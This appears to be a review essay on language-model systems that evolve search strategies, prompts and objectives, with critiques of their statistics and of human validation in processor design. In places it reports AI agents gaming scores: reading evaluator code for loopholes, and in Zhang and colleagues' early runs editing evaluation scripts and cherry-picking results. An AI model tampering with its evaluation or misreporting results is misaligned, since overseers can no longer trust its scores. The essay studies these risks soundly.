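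Liu and colleagues do not report the outer loop's cost separately. A run of 100 trials allows about ten new strategies, so the loop should add roughly a tenth more model calls, plus any retries. EvoX and a rival called GEPA each needed less than $1 in total model fees to pass a score of 0.031 on the Heilbronn problem, while ShinkaEvolve needed $7.60 and OpenEvolve $15.40. GEPA then levelled off at 0.0323, while EvoX reached 0.0339.

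### Adapting by formula and by written notes

AdaEvolve, which gave mixed results in the processor searches, leaves the strategy's code alone and adjusts it at three levels. Within each island, it tracks recent progress with a running average:

G = ρ × (previous G) + (1 − ρ) × δ²

Here δ is the fractional improvement on the island's best score, or zero if there was none, and ρ controls how quickly old progress fades. The chance of exploring, as opposed to refining a strong candidate, is then

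0.1 + 0.6 / (1 + √G)

leaving out a tiny constant. A stalled island explores 70% of the time. The trouble is that the formula hardly moves. Even an island that improved by 10% on every trial would have a G of 0.01 and still explore about 65% of the time. The ablation for this level replaced the formula with a fixed 30% chance of exploring, and the average circle-packing score fell from 2.629 to 2.591. Unless the released code differs from the printed formula, that result may mostly show that exploring more is better, not that adapting is.

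The next level divides the budget between islands according to their recent gains, measured against the best score on any island. Suppose one island improves from 100 to 110 and another from 1 to 1.5. If each gain were measured against the island's own score, the weaker island would look five times as productive. Measured against the best score, its gain is a twentieth of the other's, so the stronger island gets more trials.

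When every island stalls, a separate model proposes a new tactic in words. This level contributes the most. Removing it gave the worst result in the ablation on both tasks, with circle packing falling to 2.521 and signal filtering falling from 0.718 to 0.548. In one run, the packing score had been stuck at 2.541 for eight trials when the model suggested a standard routine for constrained optimisation, and the next trial reached 2.610. The Berkeley researchers supplied this kind of idea about the problem by hand when their searches stalled.

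The model writes these tactics by reading the evaluator's source code and working out "what is *actually* rewarded or penalized". This method works as well for finding loopholes as for finding improvements.

In *SEAEVO*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) make such ideas part of the search's memory. Their system, SeaEvo, is added to an existing search program. Before writing code, the model diagnoses the parent program's weaknesses and describes its plan in plain language. The system stores that plan with the candidate and groups candidates by the meaning of their plans, so two different-looking programs with the same idea count as one approach. It then shows the model plans from the parent's own group and from another group, preferring ones that succeed where the parent fails. Every ten generations, a model reviews the whole archive and lists which approaches are working, which have stopped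 producing improvements and which haven't been tried.

On circle packing, the full system raised the average from 2.502 to 2.630 and the cost per run from $0.54 to $0.71. The periodic review was the most useful single part, averaging 2.563 by itself. Without the review, the written plans and the retrieval of other plans together averaged only 2.517. The full system's results also varied far less between runs, although three runs per setting are few for judging variation.

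SeaEvo's GPU-placement result has the same weakness as EvoX's. The average was 43.6 with a standard deviation of 29.8, because one run scored 78.0 and the other two averaged about 26.4. Luo and colleagues report an average improvement of 32% over ShinkaEvolve on four systems tasks, but the improvement would be about 16% if the exceptional run had scored like the other two. The gain on balancing the parts of a large AI model across processors looks more reliable, because the score was 0.196 against 0.133 and varied very little between runs.

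### Rewriting the prompt

The static prompt is harder to automate than the strategy, because testing a prompt properly requires running a whole search. The differences between prompts can be small. In the processor experiments, a minimal prompt slightly beat a detailed one.

*AlgoEvolve* (Sharma and Shroff, 2026) evolves prompts for a search that writes stock-trading programs. A fixed prompt describes the data and the required format. A second prompt has four replaceable parts: how to change the code, what to focus on, what to avoid and how to reason about past results. After each run of the search, a stronger model reads a performance report and rewrites exactly one of these parts. The report includes the learning curve, the share of programs that crashed, and the best program's return and consistency. The system can also combine parts from two successful prompts.

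Changing one part at a time makes it easier to see what a change did. With a fixed prompt, the search had added so many conditions over eight generations that its programs stopped trading. With evolving prompts, the best program lost 1.59% in the third round. The model then rewrote the focus to call for structurally different programs, and the next round gained 4.82%. The rewrite may have caused the recovery, but the market also changed between rounds.

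| | Fixed prompt | Evolved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily return | 0.10% | 0.31% |
| Daily volatility | 0.29% | 0.88% |
| Annualised Sharpe ratio | 5.71 | 5.60 |
| Largest fall from a peak | 0.42% | 1.59% |

The Sharpe ratio divides the average return by its volatility, so it measures reward per unit of risk. The evolved prompt tripled both the return and the risk. A trader could have got about the same result by tripling the size of the old program's bets, so the claim that evolved prompts consistently beat the human one holds only for raw return.

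Even the Sharpe ratios are very uncertain. The evolved prompt's ratio of 5.60 covers 30 trading days, and the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio over that period is roughly 2.9. That prompt was also the best in its population, which averaged 1.21. The published algorithm picks the best prompt by its results on the test period, so the test period is effectively part of the training.

### Dropping the fixed workflow

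Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026) argue in *EurekAgent* that general coding agents are now good enough to decide how to search. Their system has no fixed rule for choosing which earlier solutions to build on or how to request changes. One agent session prepares the software, another proposes several hypotheses, and parallel sessions each develop one of them using any method they choose. Later rounds start from a ranked record of everything tried so far. People set the number of rounds and parallel sessions, the time limits and the maximum cost.

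The researchers focused instead on the environment the agents work in. The agents submit candidates to an evaluator they cannot read or edit, and parallel sessions cannot copy one another during a round. AdaEvolve, by contrast, shows the model the evaluator's code. Hiding the code denies the agents some useful information but makes the score harder to game.

With Claude Code running the open model GLM-5.1, EurekAgent packed 26 circles with radii summing to 2.635999 for under $11. The previous best AI result under the same rules was 2.635986. Those rules allow circles to overlap or cross the boundary by up to a millionth. Enlarging every radius by half a millionth would stay within that tolerance and add 0.000013 to the sum, which is the entire difference between the two results. The improvement may therefore come more from the tolerance than from a better arrangement. EurekAgent's result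 on a GPU program is more substantial. Its version ran 4.3% faster than the best human entry when Xin and colleagues timed both on the same machine.

Xin and colleagues do not compare their agents with a fixed workflow using the same model and budget, so we can't tell from their results how much the agents' freedom contributed. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *FreeEvolve*. They let Claude Code run an entire search for improvements to another agent's harness, the software and instructions around its model. Claude Code followed a short instruction file but chose what to test, how often to repeat a test and when to stop. With a handwritten file, it raised the other agent's scores by an average of only 0.6 percentage points across four benchmarks.

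They then had a second agent rewrite the instruction file, judging each version by the results of complete searches that used it. The rewritten files added another 6.9 points on average. A model that rewrote the file without seeing any results did worse on all four benchmarks. Letting the system choose its own strategy apparently helped little until it had evidence about which choices worked.

### Telling a good strategy from a lucky one

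It takes many trials to learn which search strategy works better. Suppose one strategy has a 5% chance of finding an improvement on each trial and another has a 10% chance. In a window of ten trials, the better strategy finds nothing 35% of the time. Telling the two apart reliably would take more than 400 trials of each, but an EvoX run has only 100 trials in total. Repeating a strategy later in the run doesn't solve the problem, because by then the candidates have changed and improvements are harder to find.

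Noisy scores make this problem worse. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) ran many evaluations in parallel, and they competed for the same computer. Several times, programs ranked differently during the search than in a quieter validation run. An outer loop that uses only the noisy scores would reward some strategies for chance differences in timing.

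A strategy can also be good at raising the training score and nothing else. Kong and colleagues varied the model that ran the search on a set of customer-service tasks:

| Model running the search | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.2% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.5% | 51.7% |

The weaker model did slightly better on the training score but achieved nothing on tasks the search had not used. EvoX's J and AdaEvolve's G would not show this, since both use only the score that guides the search. Kong and colleagues found EvoX ahead of OpenEvolve on held-out tasks in three of four benchmarks, by 1.2 to 5.4 points, and slightly behind in the fourth. They ran each search only once, so those gaps could also be luck.

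People also still choose the settings of the outer loop. Liu and colleagues chose the window length, the stall threshold and the formula for J. AdaEvolve's users supply only the problem, an evaluator, a model name and a trial budget, but its designers had already fixed the thresholds and the range of exploration. These choices can matter as much as the ones they replace. Luo and colleagues found that SeaEvo's average circle-packing score fell from 2.630 with a review every 10 generations to 2.563 with one every 5 and 2.574 with one every 20, losing around half of the system's gain.

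The system can also choose some of these settings itself. In *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026), an agent edits the search mechanism and decides how many trials the next stretch should run and when it should stop. The agent does not control the evaluator. The same is true in FreeEvolve, where people also set the goal and the resource limits.

For processor design, the number of trials is likely to be the main obstacle. Testing ten prompts three times each would take 30 complete searches, or over 40 trillion simulated instructions at the scale of the October cache experiments. One way to reduce the computation would be to learn search instructions on fast problems and reuse them on slow ones. Kong and colleagues found some support for this. Instructions learned on customer-service tasks scored 64.3% on abstract puzzles, compared with 59.8% for instructions learned on the puzzles themselves.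 But the same instructions lowered the score on command-line tasks from 81.4% to 76.5%, and Kong and colleagues suspect that differences in hardware and running conditions caused the drop. Moving to a simulator that needs hours per candidate would be a bigger change than those differences.

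## Letting the system write its own objective

A search strategy is easy to judge because the scoring function stays the same. The coding agent in *AgentDiscover* (2026) decides what to try, but a fixed evaluator scores every candidate, so its scores can be compared with those of any other strategy. When the system rewrites the scoring function, scores are no longer comparable. A candidate that earns 90 under the new function isn't necessarily better than one that earned 70 under the old one, so judging the new objective requires some standard outside it.

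*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that modify YouTube's video-ranking model. The system can compare versions by their prediction error when an agent changes how the model trains or how its layers connect, but not when an agent changes the reward, which defines what the model learns to predict. A model that predicts only clicks will have a lower error than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, simply because its task is easier.

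The system therefore scores new rewards on separate measures, such as how well the model predicts which videos people watch for a long time. It then tests the most promising rewards on live traffic. Engineers, not the agents, chose the live metrics, ranked them by importance and set limits on side effects. One agent-written reward added a factor for whether the viewer is actively engaging with the site. It raised the main YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and the metric for that part of the site by 0.17%. Both gains are small but statistically significant.

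### How a proxy fails

A proxy P stands in for a goal G that is too slow, expensive or vague to measure on every trial. Proxy failure happens when a search moves from candidate x to candidate y and

P(y) > P(x), but G(y) < G(x).

Goodhart's law is the warning that a measure can lose its value once it becomes a target. A proxy can track the goal well across ordinary candidates and still fail in a search, because the search selects candidates with unusually high proxy scores, and these include the ones the proxy overrates most.

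Suppose a molecule's real value as an antibiotic is its activity against bacteria multiplied by its suitability as a drug, each on a scale from 0 to 1, but the search scores only activity.

| Molecule | Activity (the proxy) | Suitability | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

The search picks B, which raises the proxy by 50% but lowers the real value by 36%. Multiplying the score by suitability fixes this case. But suppose molecule C scores 0.8 on both counts and also poisons patients. The repaired score ranks C first, at 0.64, and the score alone doesn't reveal the mistake. A person or program has to examine C and add the missing fact.

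### Three tasks that go by one name

"Writing the objective" can mean three different things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Task | In the cache example | What could justify the change |
|---|---|---|
| Refining a proxy for a fixed goal | Dropping the penalty for cache misses, because only speed matters | Designs chosen under the new score run faster |
| Trading off stated goals | Deciding how much speed a 10% power saving is worth | The preferences of the people who will use or pay for the chip |
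| Changing the goal | Making the cache harder to attack instead of faster | An argument that security matters more here |

Experiments can settle whether a refinement worked, because the goal provides the test. They can also show which combinations of speed and power are achievable, but not which to prefer. When the goal changes, a better result on the new goal can't justify the change, because candidates that suit a goal will score well on it whatever the goal is.

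### SAGA

Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, built a system called SAGA that revises its objectives between searches. They argue that scientists rarely know the right objectives at the start and usually find them by looking at what goes wrong. One round works like this:

1. A planner reads the goal, any background and the last round's report, and proposes objectives. Each has a direction (maximise or minimise) and may have a weight.
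2. An implementer turns each objective into a scoring function. It reuses an existing function if one fits. Otherwise it searches the web for a method, writes the code and tests it. If it can't find a reliable way to compute an objective, it asks the planner to revise the plan.
3. An optimiser runs the inner loop, searching for candidates that score well under the current objectives.
4. An analyser studies how the scores moved, examines individual candidates and reports problems. It can also end the run.

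SAGA has three modes. In co-pilot mode, scientists can revise both the planner's objectives and the analyser's report. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the report, and in autopilot mode, they give no input on either.

| Application | Compared with | Reported result | Laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics for *E. coli* | Language-model systems; SAGA's optimiser with its starting objectives | More candidates passed every computed check than from the language-model systems | 28 molecules, 4 active, 1 of them with little toxicity |
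| Nanobodies (small antibodies) against PD-L1, a target in cancer treatment | BoltzGen and Germinal, two specialised design tools | Equal or better on most computed metrics, with 2 to 5 times fewer evaluations | 24 designs, 3 bound the target |
| DNA sequences that switch genes on in one type of liver cell | Specialised models and agents | 19% to 176% better across computed metrics | None |
| Magnets and superhard materials | TextGrad, a language-model optimiser, with fixed objectives | More balanced scores; much higher hardness and stiffness | None; physics calculations |
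| Separating mixed liquids | A learning agent that maximised purity alone | Lower cost, purity still close to ideal | None; simulation |

The antibiotic search is the clearest example of a proxy objective failing and then being repaired. With its starting objectives fixed, the optimiser raised predicted activity but produced molecules that looked much less like usable drugs. In autopilot mode, the analyser found that activity and drug-likeness were moving in opposite directions, and that the top molecules contained too many chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. The planner then added a score for metabolic stability and a filter for drug-likeness, and more of the next molecules passed the hidden checks. An expert later confirmed that the stability score was correct.

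The laboratory results are more modest. Four of the 28 molecules cut bacterial growth by more than 80% at 128 micrograms per millilitre, and only alongside a second compound that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to penetrate. Three of the four also harmed human cells at the dose that stopped the bacteria, although low toxicity had been an objective from the start. The fourth, compound 8, is chemically unlike known antibiotics and showed little toxicity, but it needed the full 128 micrograms per millilitre. Du and colleagues present it as a starting point for further work, which seems fair. The experiment shows that a predicted toxicity score can still be a poor proxy for actual toxicity after several rounds of refinement.

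Three of the 24 nanobodies bound their target, with dissociation constants of 300 to 400 nanomolar (lower means tighter binding). No single standard metric separated these three from the other designs at the usual 0.05 significance level, but SAGA's combined score did, with a p-value of 0.03. The team had already picked designs with high combined scores, which made it harder for that score to separate them. But with only three binders, the p-value would have risen above 0.05 if one of them had ranked two or three places lower, and nobody has yet repeated the test on a new batch.

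Neither laboratory test included candidates from a search with fixed objectives, so the tests can't show that revising the objectives produced better molecules. The computed comparisons also tend to be set up in SAGA's favour. In the separation task, the rival agent maximised purity, but Du and colleagues judged it on equipment cost and the flow of material as well. An engineer could have included cost in its objectives from the start. A more useful comparison would be between SAGA and an expert who spends an hour listing every objective that seems relevant.

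Two other results isolate the effect of the objectives better because they don't use SAGA's own search. Du and colleagues gave SAGA's antibiotic objectives to REINVENT4, an established program for generating molecules, and its results improved. TextGrad's results also improved when they gave it the DNA objectives.

### What the scientists added, and what they had already supplied

Autopilot did about as well as the modes with human feedback on several tasks. It matched them on all five measures for superhard materials. On the DNA task, its sequences were about as specific to the chosen cell type and did better on diversity and stability. But chemists in co-pilot mode raised early the problem of molecules that are hard to make, and without them the system took a different route.

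Human involvement seems to have mattered more for the weights. In the separation task, the final design depends heavily on how much each objective counts, and the results varied more when people intervened less. This fits the distinction between refining objectives and trading them off. A chemistry paper can supply a formula for hardness or metabolic stability, but not the amount of purity a particular factory should give up for cheaper equipment. The evidence is thin, though, and some of the variation could come from the search itself.

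Autopilot still started with a lot of human input. People wrote the goal and the background, chose the starting objectives, usually set up an optimiser suited to the task, and picked the evaluation metrics, which were hidden from SAGA during a run. The goal also stated much of what the objectives should measure. For superhard materials, it listed high hardness, high stiffness, appropriate brittleness and thermodynamic stability. The planner then proposed standard measures of those properties, and the final evaluation also used standard measures of them. In the magnet comparison, the researchers had specified magnetic density and low supply risk as targets in advance, and the co-pilot run added the second target in its second round.

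So SAGA mainly shows that a system can refine proxies for a goal that people have described. In a semi-pilot run on magnets, for example, the starting score measured how concentrated the supply of each element was, as a way to avoid rare earths. In the third round, SAGA proposed an index that penalises rare earths directly, which measured the same goal more closely.

SAGA also made trade-offs by setting and changing weights, but its set-up fixed some of them in advance. For antibiotics, the system multiplied the separate scores together, so doubling the activity score always made up for halving the drug-likeness score, even if a doctor or chemist would disagree with that trade-off.

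### Many objectives and a vote

Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, guide the search by a vote among a collection of objectives, so that it doesn't depend on any single one. They tested this on 3-SAT, a classic puzzle in which a program must set many true-or-false variables so that every three-part condition in a long list holds. Their solver simulates a physical system that settles into a solution, and the search looks for changes that let it settle in fewer steps.

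A solver can look fast on small puzzles but perform very badly on large ones, and testing every design on large puzzles takes too much compute. An objective agent therefore writes formulas that estimate large-puzzle performance from the available tests. A meta-agent periodically reviews these formulas, raises or lowers their influence, and suggests what the next one should measure. The schedule of puzzle sizes and step limits stays fixed during a run, so the formulas can affect how test results are interpreted and which designs get the longer tests, but they can't change the tests themselves.

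Before the meta-agent's adjustments, each formula's voting weight is proportional to

max(median agreement, 0) × 0.9^age

Agreement measures how similarly two formulas rank the designs, from −1 to 1, and age is the number of rounds since the formula was written. A five-round-old formula with a median agreement of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.47, slightly less than a new one with a median agreement of 0.5. A formula that mostly disagrees with the others gets zero weight. The system then averages the rankings using these weights.

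The search produced 414 solvers and 42 objectives, including one that a person wrote at the start. On new puzzles with 2,560 variables, the leading solver needed a median of about 655,000 steps. A tuned version of the original solver had solved fewer than half of the puzzles after 25 million steps, so the improvement was more than 38-fold. That improvement reflects the whole search, including the new solver code, so Zhang and colleagues reran the search with different objectives to see what the generated ones contributed. "Reach" is the largest puzzle size at which a solver finishes more than half of 100 puzzles within the step limit. Every run began with a reach of 453.

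| What guided the search | Reach after 56 designs | Final reach | Total designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting with the meta-agent | 905 | 1,280 | 166 |
| Voting without the meta-agent | 905 | 905 | 166 |
| The human-written objective, first run | 1,280 | 2,560 | 166 |
| The human-written objective, second run | 640 | 640 | 166 |
| One model-written objective, kept fixed | 905 | 905 | 62 |
| Share of 320-variable puzzles solved | 453 | 453 | 62 |

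The two runs with the single human-written objective produced the best result and one of the weaker ones. Each step up the size scale multiplies the number of variables by about 1.4, and on that scale the two runs average 1,280 variables, the same size the voting system reached. The first run also produced the fastest solver in the study, with a median of 497,000 steps at 2,560 variables. On this evidence, the generated objectives did not improve on the expert's formula. They may have made the outcome steadier, but the table has only one voting run to compare with the two expert runs, which ended far apart.

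Voting did correct one overconfident ranking. The human-written objective fits a curve to a solver's results and predicts how much computation it would need at 2,000 variables. It ranked design 247 second in the archive because the design's results on small puzzles followed a nearly perfect curve, but nobody had tested it beyond 320 variables. The vote ranked it 172nd because many of the later formulas reward results on large puzzles. Design 247 might still be good, but a search guided by the human-written objective would have built on it without that evidence. Overall, the two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.96.

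People had also anticipated this error, warning in the goal they gave the system that solvers often scale well on small puzzles and then "exponentially" worse on large ones. The generated objectives shifted from extrapolating curves to rewarding demonstrated results, which is a sensible way to act on that warning but again refines a proxy.

Some of the generated formulas misread the tests. Ten of them tried to charge solvers for failures using

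adjusted cost = steps + u / (1 − u) × step limit

where u is the share of puzzles left unsolved. The program stops each test as soon as more than half the puzzles are solved, so successful tests usually record a u of about 0.49. The formula treats the other 49% as failures and adds 96% of the step limit to the cost of a solver that may have been about to finish them. An agent can write a reasonable-looking formula and get it wrong because it doesn't know how the data came about. The meta-agent's last review gave all ten a weight of zero. It gave zero to the human-written objective too, although that formula had led to the fastest solver.

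A vote can't remove an error that most voters share. One group of 23 similar formulas held 74% of the voting weight, rising to 90% after the meta-agent's adjustments, and every agent ran on the same language model. The test puzzles left a bigger gap, because they all came from a generator that hides a known solution in each one. On hard puzzles made without a hidden solution, the leading solver needed 74% more steps than the tuned original. The stated goal was to solve hard 3-SAT problems in general, but no formula based on the fixed tests could have revealed this weakness.

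### A model's opinion inside the score

In ASI-ARCH, people wrote the scoring formula but made a language model's verdict part of it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, used the system to design layers for language models, starting from a published design called DeltaNet. It scored each candidate as

fitness = [σ(gain in training loss) + σ(gain on benchmarks) + judge] / 3

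The function σ maps each gain to a value between 0 and 1 and flattens out as gains grow. The judge is a model that rates complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty on a scale of 1 to 10, and the system rescales the result to between 0 and 1. One extra point from the judge therefore adds about 0.037 to the fitness.

That amount matters more as the search goes on. Once the leading candidates all have large measured gains, σ maps those gains to nearly equal scores, so the judge's rating decides more of the ranking. Xu and colleagues intended this, to stop any one metric from dominating. They take the steady rise in the judge's ratings throughout the run as evidence of more refined designs. But the ratings would also rise if the search were learning to produce whatever the judge rates highly. Running the same search without the judge would help to separate these explanations, but the paper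 reports no such run.

The judge's scale is open to doubt. Xu and colleagues fixed DeltaNet at 5 points and an improved version, Gated DeltaNet, at 10, so even a candidate far better than Gated DeltaNet can't score above 10. In the paper's largest test, Gated DeltaNet averaged 50.46, below DeltaNet's 51.04. The judge was also supposed to consider efficiency, yet the five finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. Measuring speed directly would have been a better proxy than the judge's opinion of it.

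The final results don't depend on the judge, because the team retrained the best candidates at larger sizes and tested them on benchmarks. The best of the five finalists gained an average of 0.97 points over DeltaNet, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, a strong human design. Most of the improvement came on benchmarks that had guided the search, where the five finalists gained 0.77 points on average, compared with 0.29 on six new ones. The search found better designs, but these tests can't show whether the judge helped.

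The judge's task is closest to trading off stated goals. People named the qualities, and the model decided for each candidate how much elegance made up for extra complexity. People can object to a weight that is written down, but here the weight is hidden in the model's ratings and could change from one candidate to the next.

### Nobody has shown a system choosing a better goal

In all four studies that let a model shape the objective, people set the goal, and it stayed fixed. The YouTube agents come closest to redefining success, since they write what the ranking model learns to optimize, but engineers still decide which live metrics count. One change to the model raised the page's metric by 0.12% and left the YouTube-wide metric flat, and the engineers' ranking of the metrics was the guide to whether the change was worthwhile.

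In preliminary runs with fewer restrictions, Zhang and colleagues saw their agents drift away from the goal, edit the evaluation scripts and pick out favourable results, so they went back to fixed roles and fixed tests. But they observe that human scientists also change their criteria for success as they learn more, often for good reasons. Researchers can't tell a sensible change of goal from drift by the scores alone, because in both cases the system does better on the new objective and may do worse on the old one. Zhang and colleagues note that adding a higher-level objective to judge the change only moves the problem up a level.

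Even when the goal is fixed, people still decide what kind of solution to look for. Du and colleagues acknowledge that SAGA, given only the goal of curing a disease, can't yet choose whether to design a small molecule, a nanobody or a DNA sequence.

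## Building the tests and deciding what to accept

*Agentic Architect* forecasts that the architect will become a validator. Validation consists of several tasks, and a machine can help with each to a different degree.

| Task | What someone has to settle | What a machine can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Building the evaluator | Whether the score measures what people want | Write the code and run it |
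| Choosing workloads | Whether the traces resemble what the chip will run | Measure how traces differ |
| Spotting exploited flaws | Whether a design won by breaking the test | Search code and logs for known tricks |
| Checking generalisation | Whether the gain survives elsewhere | Run the held-out tests |
| Explaining the result | Which part of the design produces the gain | Remove parts one at a time and measure again |
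| Committing | Whether the evidence justifies the money | Estimate costs and odds |

### With and without a ready-made evaluator

The most direct evidence on building an evaluator comes from *ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems acting as computer architects. It tests four agents on the same 20 design problems under three conditions. Six problems concern parts of a processor core, such as caches and branch predictors, and six concern larger systems, including how processors exchange data. The rest cover memory controllers, AI accelerators and hardware that computes inside memory. Eight simulators score the designs.

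- **Full harness.** The agent gets starter files, a working test set-up and repeated scores from the official evaluator.
- **Simulator source.** The agent gets the simulator's code and has to build its own experiments. The first valid official score ends the run.
- **No simulator.** The agent gets only the constraints and a description or sample of the workload. It has to write its own performance model and predict how well its design will do before submitting it.

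Each score is the agent's result divided by that of a baseline design, such as LRU for cache replacement. This ratio is used for metrics where higher is better, such as IPC, and is inverted for those where lower is better, such as cycles, so a score above 1 always means the agent beat the baseline. The table gives the geometric mean of the scores for valid designs, followed by the share of all 20 problems on which the agent beat the baseline.

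| Agent | Full harness | Simulator source | No simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.74 (85%) | 1.88 (95%) | 1.21 (65%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.68 (85%) | 1.90 (85%) | 0.61 (25%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.75 (85%) | 1.32 (60%) | 0.72 (35%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.00 (60%) | 0.73 (35%) | 0.45 (30%) |

Gemma 4 31B did as well as GPT-5.5 with the full harness, but without a simulator it fell well below the baseline, while GPT-5.5 stayed above it. This is why Wang and colleagues warn that good optimisation scores make agents look more autonomous than they are. With the full harness, people have already chosen the objective, the permitted changes, the simulator and the feedback, so the score doesn't show whether an agent could manage without that help. Wang and colleagues put ArchAgent and *Agentic Architect* in the same category.

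One of GPT-5.5's runs shows how much feedback from the simulator matters. Eight processors connected in a ring had to combine their data. The agent's first idea, an algorithm that needs fewer steps, was reasonable, but it took 64,772 cycles in the simulator, about four times the baseline's 15,775, because the data had to travel too far around the ring. The agent then went back to the original algorithm, split the data into smaller overlapping pieces and reduced the time to 10,188 cycles.

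GPT-5.5 did better on average with the simulator's source code than with the full harness. Much of the difference comes from one problem, a design for computing inside memory, where it only matched the baseline with the full harness. With the source code, it wrote a script that tried many configurations and found one that scored 18.75. Without that problem, its averages would be about 1.79 with the full harness and 1.67 with the source code. It still did better with the source code on 65% of the problems, so a ready-made evaluator can also hold back an agent that is able to build its own experiments.

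The other agents often submitted their first design without running the simulator. Gemini 3.5 Flash ran it before its first submission on 60% of the problems, Gemma on 30% and Flash-Lite on 15%. When they didn't run it, they usually read the simulator's code, edited the design and submitted it.

Without a simulator, the agents could usually produce a working design but couldn't tell whether it was any good. Of the 80 designs submitted in this condition, 56 ran and met the constraints. Of those, 31 did worse than the baseline, including 19 that the agent had predicted would do better. On one memory problem, GPT-5.5 predicted 41.8 gigabytes per second for its design and 38.6 for the baseline, but the simulator measured 62.9 and 72.5.

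GPT-5.5 wrote a working performance model for 18 of the 20 problems. The median correlation between the performance model's ranking of candidate designs and the simulator's was 0.20, which means it ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues set the pass mark at a correlation of 0.6 on at least three measured designs, and GPT-5.5 passed on 3 of the 20 problems. With exactly three designs, only a perfect ranking passes, and a random ranking is perfect one time in six, so the three passes are little evidence of skill.

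These results come from one run per agent, problem and condition, and GPT-5.5 used different agent software from the others. Stronger models have come out since. The benchmark also didn't test human architects, so it can't show whether, or by how much, people would beat the agents at judging a design without measuring it, and people might also do poorly at this.

### Building the test that decides

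Even in the source-code condition, people supplied the workloads, the metric, the baseline and the official evaluator. The agents only had to build experiments for their own use. A mistake in those experiments lowers the agent's performance, which shows up in the official score. If an agent builds the evaluator that decides which designs to accept, its mistakes may go undetected.

Software testing gives some idea of the risk of letting AI systems write their own tests. Coding agents now run the tests they write and fix any that don't work, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, concludes that these tests still catch fewer faults than tests written by people. If a test suite always passes, the code may be correct or the tests may be weak. One way to find out is to plant faults in the code and count how many the tests catch, which a machine can also do.

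*System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* (2026), a chapter of *Architecture 2.0*, an online textbook from Harvard on AI in processor design, sets a stricter rule. A system may change a test or constraint only if its evaluators keep an independent check that the system can't modify or bypass. The rule lets machines build most of the evaluator, but someone still has to decide what the independent check should cover.

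Deciding what to accept often depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Architecture 2.0's *What the Architect Owns* (2026) gives the example of a packaging engineer who knows that splitting a chip in a certain way will disrupt its power supply. An agent given only the written constraints could propose that split and score well. The book therefore recommends that architects collect such knowledge from colleagues and turn it into explicit rules before the search starts.

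*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) used very small experiments to test how missing knowledge affects AI code review. Each experiment had five short functions with one planted bug apiece. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years, in every run. The last experiment used bugs that only someone who knew the particular business or system would recognise, and gave the AI reviewers no specification. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. A written specification would turn many of these bugs into simple rule violations, but someone who knows the rules would have to write it.

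Choosing workloads raises the same difficulty. A program can group traces by how they use memory and pick a varied set, which is roughly what an architect did well for the prefetcher in *Agentic Architect*. But the traces can't show what customers will run in three years, when the chip is on sale. Sales staff and software teams may predict this better than the architect or the model.

Shao (2026) described a similar division of work in a student project. Fewer than ten students, most of them doing this for the first time, took a graphics processor from concept to almost ready for manufacture in six months. AI helped with scripts, unit tests and the tedious parts of the hardware code, while the students did the architectural reasoning "in the old-fashioned way".

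### Checking work that someone else did

If machines do most of the design work, people may lose the skills they need to check it. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. An operator who watches an automatic system has to notice when it fails, diagnose the fault and sometimes take over. This takes skills that come from running the plant, and those skills fade without use. Automation also tends to leave people with the tasks that designers didn't know how to automate, which are often the hardest.

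The argument applies only partly to chip design. A plant operator may have minutes to react, whereas an architect can spend a week on a finished design and rerun any test. The worry about diagnosis applies more directly. Gupta and colleagues had to understand their simulator well to notice that a winning cache policy was fast because the simulator had dropped writes. Someone who had only read the final scores would probably have accepted it. None of the processor studies follows architects over several years to see whether their judgement gets worse, so for chip design the worry is plausible but untested.

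Studies of peer review suggest that doing similar work oneself isn't enough to catch errors reliably either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which experimenters inserted errors into manuscripts. Reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors, and training helped little. Peer reviewers are usually active researchers in the field, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain why they missed so many.

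AI reviewers can do better on some errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several models and two commercial tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. The papers and errors differed from those in the human trials, so these results don't prove that AI reviewers are better than human ones. Litvak also didn't count false alarms, so a system could catch most of the planted errors by objecting to every sentence.

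Between them, the systems caught 93 errors. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This gap is worrying for design loops because a flawed evaluator often fails by leaving something out, as the simulator did with the dropped writes.

Pooling reviewers works well only if they make different mistakes. In one study that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites, nine AI judges made the same errors so often that their votes were worth about two independent ones. This is compatible with Litvak's result. When reviewers combine their lists of problems, one good reviewer is enough to flag a problem, whereas a vote misses any problem that most of them overlook. But someone then has to go through all the false alarms in the combined list.

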